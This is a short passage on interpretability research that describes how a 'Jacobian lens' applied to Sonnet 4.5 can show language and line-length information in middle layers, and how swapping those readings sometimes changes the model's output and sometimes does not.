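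A word can be visible in the middle layers without affecting what the model does next. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and other languages, then used the Jacobian lens to replace the model's representation of the passage's language with that of another language, such as Spanish with French. When they asked for a famous author who wrote in the language of a Spanish passage, the swap changed the answer from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when they asked the model to continue the passage, it kept writing fluent Spanish, even though the lens had shown "Spanish" about equally often in both tasks.

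The model can also use information that the lens doesn't show. Sonnet 4.5 continued a text with lines of a fixed width and broke the lines in roughly the right place, so it must have kept track of their length, but the lens showed no numbers. When the team asked how many characters a line had, numbers appeared in the readings, and swapping them changed the answer.
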